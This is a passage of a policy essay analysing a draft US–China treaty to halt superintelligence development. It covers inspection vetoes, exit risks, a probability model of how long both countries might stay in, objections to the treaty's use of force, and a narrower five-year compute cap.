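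The rules for short-notice inspections are a more serious weakness, because the Council must approve each inspection by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. The draft also makes no exception to the consensus rule when the Council decides whether one of its own members has cheated.

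The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under international control and allowed no country to veto punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union rejected it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that plans for international control of AI face some of the same obstacles. Keeping the vetoes would make Scher and colleagues' draft easier for the two powers to sign, but it would reassure each less about the other. Each would still run its own intelligence operation and receive everything the technical body learned.

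Rivalry would also strain the agreement from outside. The authors estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The agreement therefore depends on keeping chips from outsiders, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones. The authors suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear sites. That might work in peacetime, but a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would probably end cooperation over the most important chip factories.

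The exit terms would be hard to enforce against the United States or China. A government that believes its supreme interests are in danger is unlikely to destroy its best chips before leaving the treaty. Smaller countries would have less choice, since the two powers could cut off their supplies or attack their data centres.

The draft uses several of the devices that make commitments harder to break. Only members could buy AI chips freely, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade with non-members. Experts could revise the limits. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes small steps towards the full agreement, starting with a joint pledge not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. The two countries would later notify each other of major training runs, then test inspection methods before accepting limits.

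But the draft treaty does not adopt the measures that would do most to deter a leading power from leaving, such as shared control over chips or storing them in third countries, though the paper proposing it mentions them. The treaty also offers the United States and China few benefits outside AI. The Korea Times reported that in September the two countries agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. Losing a benefit of that size would do little to deter a government that expected a decisive lead in AI.

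### How long both countries might stay

Suppose that each of the two countries has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, whatever the other does. If h is that yearly chance, both stay for n years with probability

S(n) = (1−h)²ⁿ.

For ten years this gives 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and for twenty years 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The result is very sensitive to h.

| Yearly chance that each country leaves | Both stay 5 years | Both stay 10 years | Both stay 20 years | Half of such agreements have ended after |
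|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 45% | 17 years |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 7 years |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 1% | 3 years |

The 10% row is probably too optimistic, because in the earlier game even two countries that each had an 8% chance of leaving had reason to cheat from the start.

Exits may also be correlated, for example because one crisis drives both countries out. If ρ is the correlation between the two countries' exits in a given year, both stay that year with probability

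(1−h)² + ρh(1−h).

With h at 5% and ρ at 0.5, the chance that both countries stay is about 46% over ten years and 22% over twenty. If they only ever leave in the same year (ρ = 1), the chance rises to 60% over ten years and 36% over twenty. Correlation raises the chance here because each country's own risk stays at 5%, so when exits coincide more often, there are fewer years in which at least one country leaves. In practice, fear that the other side is about to leave could raise both countries' risks. If it raised them from 5% to 10%, the ten-year chance with independent exits (ρ = 0) would fall from 36% to 12%.

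No study estimates how often countries would leave an AI agreement. The closest figure here is for the more demanding arms agreements, which ended at a rate of 5.4% a year. For an agreement between two countries, that corresponds to each leaving at a rate of about 2.7% a year, which would give the draft a 33% chance of lasting twenty years. Assuming 5% for each country treats an AI halt as nearly twice as likely to end in a given year as those agreements were. That is a judgement, but it seems reasonable for a limit so far below what companies already do.

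The figure should be lower if both governments had turned down large training runs before signing, or if an American treaty had passed with strong support from both parties. A widely shared belief in the danger would also lower it. Finke attributes states' acceptance of intrusive nuclear inspections to such a belief. The figure should be higher if an opposition party were campaigning to leave, if one country thought it was falling behind, if either had blocked an inspection, or if a third country were building up its supply of chips.

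Countries can stay in a treaty without complying with it, so even the right exit rate would not measure compliance. Finke notes that just 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted their new climate plans by September 2025, seven months after they were due, although only the United States has ever withdrawn.

The value of a 36% chance that the treaty lasts ten years depends on how long a halt is needed. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, because they doubt that researchers will soon learn to control superintelligence. But they accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. If each country has a 5% chance of leaving each year, the chance that both stay for five years is 60%.

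### Objections and the authors' replies

The provision for military force is the most alarming part of the draft. A member could attack a data centre on "credible evidence" of a forbidden project, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues reply that states already act this way, citing the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and lets the agreement limit how force is used. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, minimise harm to civilians, stop once the threat had ended, and take no territory. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to former enemies forming a defensive alliance against a shared threat.

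These limits are useful, but the attacker would judge the evidence first and the Council would review it only afterwards. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could apparently veto a finding against itself. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how wrong such a judgement can be. The threat of attack is also much more believable against a small country than against a nuclear power, so it would be least effective against the United States and China, the two countries it is most important to restrain.

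Critics also object that the agreement would concentrate power. Two governments would control the Council and could amend the agreement for every member, and officials would track researchers and supervise computing. The authors acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course is more dangerous, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but they do not explain why other members should have no vote on amendments that bind them.

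A halt would also give up benefits that more capable AI might bring, such as new medicines. Scher and colleagues answer that people could keep using existing models and that developers could still build specialised systems. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand could reasonably decide that the lost benefits matter more than the risk.

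Some critics who also fear superintelligence think the research ban would slow safety work too, since researchers learn a lot from studying capable models and could use them as assistants. The paper replies that the first models able to do this work might be uncontrollable or unable to solve the safety problem quickly.

Governments could instead agree now and pause later. Under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan examines, the United States and China would make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. The deal could also collapse before the pause began. If each country had a 5% chance of leaving each year, there would be only a 54% chance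 that both were still in the deal by 2035.

The draft treaty already has a version of this problem. It lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by themselves. Developers have since released far more capable models, so negotiators would have to reconsider that assumption.

MIRI concedes that governments do not yet have the will to adopt its agreement. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI and supports a ban, also wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that there was "minimal appetite in Washington" for international cooperation. MIRI argues that political will can appear suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. But an agreement signed in alarm could lose support as the alarm faded.

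### A narrower agreement

Finke's fixed period of restraint would probably be easier to keep. China and the members of NATO would cap the computing power used for training for five years. If they could not then agree on conditions for relaxing the cap, they could extend it for two years or let it end. Finke does not recommend a research ban, the vaguest and most intrusive part of the MIRI draft. If that halved each leading country's yearly chance of leaving, from 5% to 2.5%, the chance that both stayed for five years would rise from 60% to 78%. But Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under the cap. If methods became three times as efficient every year, then after five years a training run at the cap would achieve what would have taken about 240 times as many operations at the start. The narrower agreement could therefore give two rivals a few years of reassurance about the largest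 training runs, but governments could not rely on it to prevent superintelligence.
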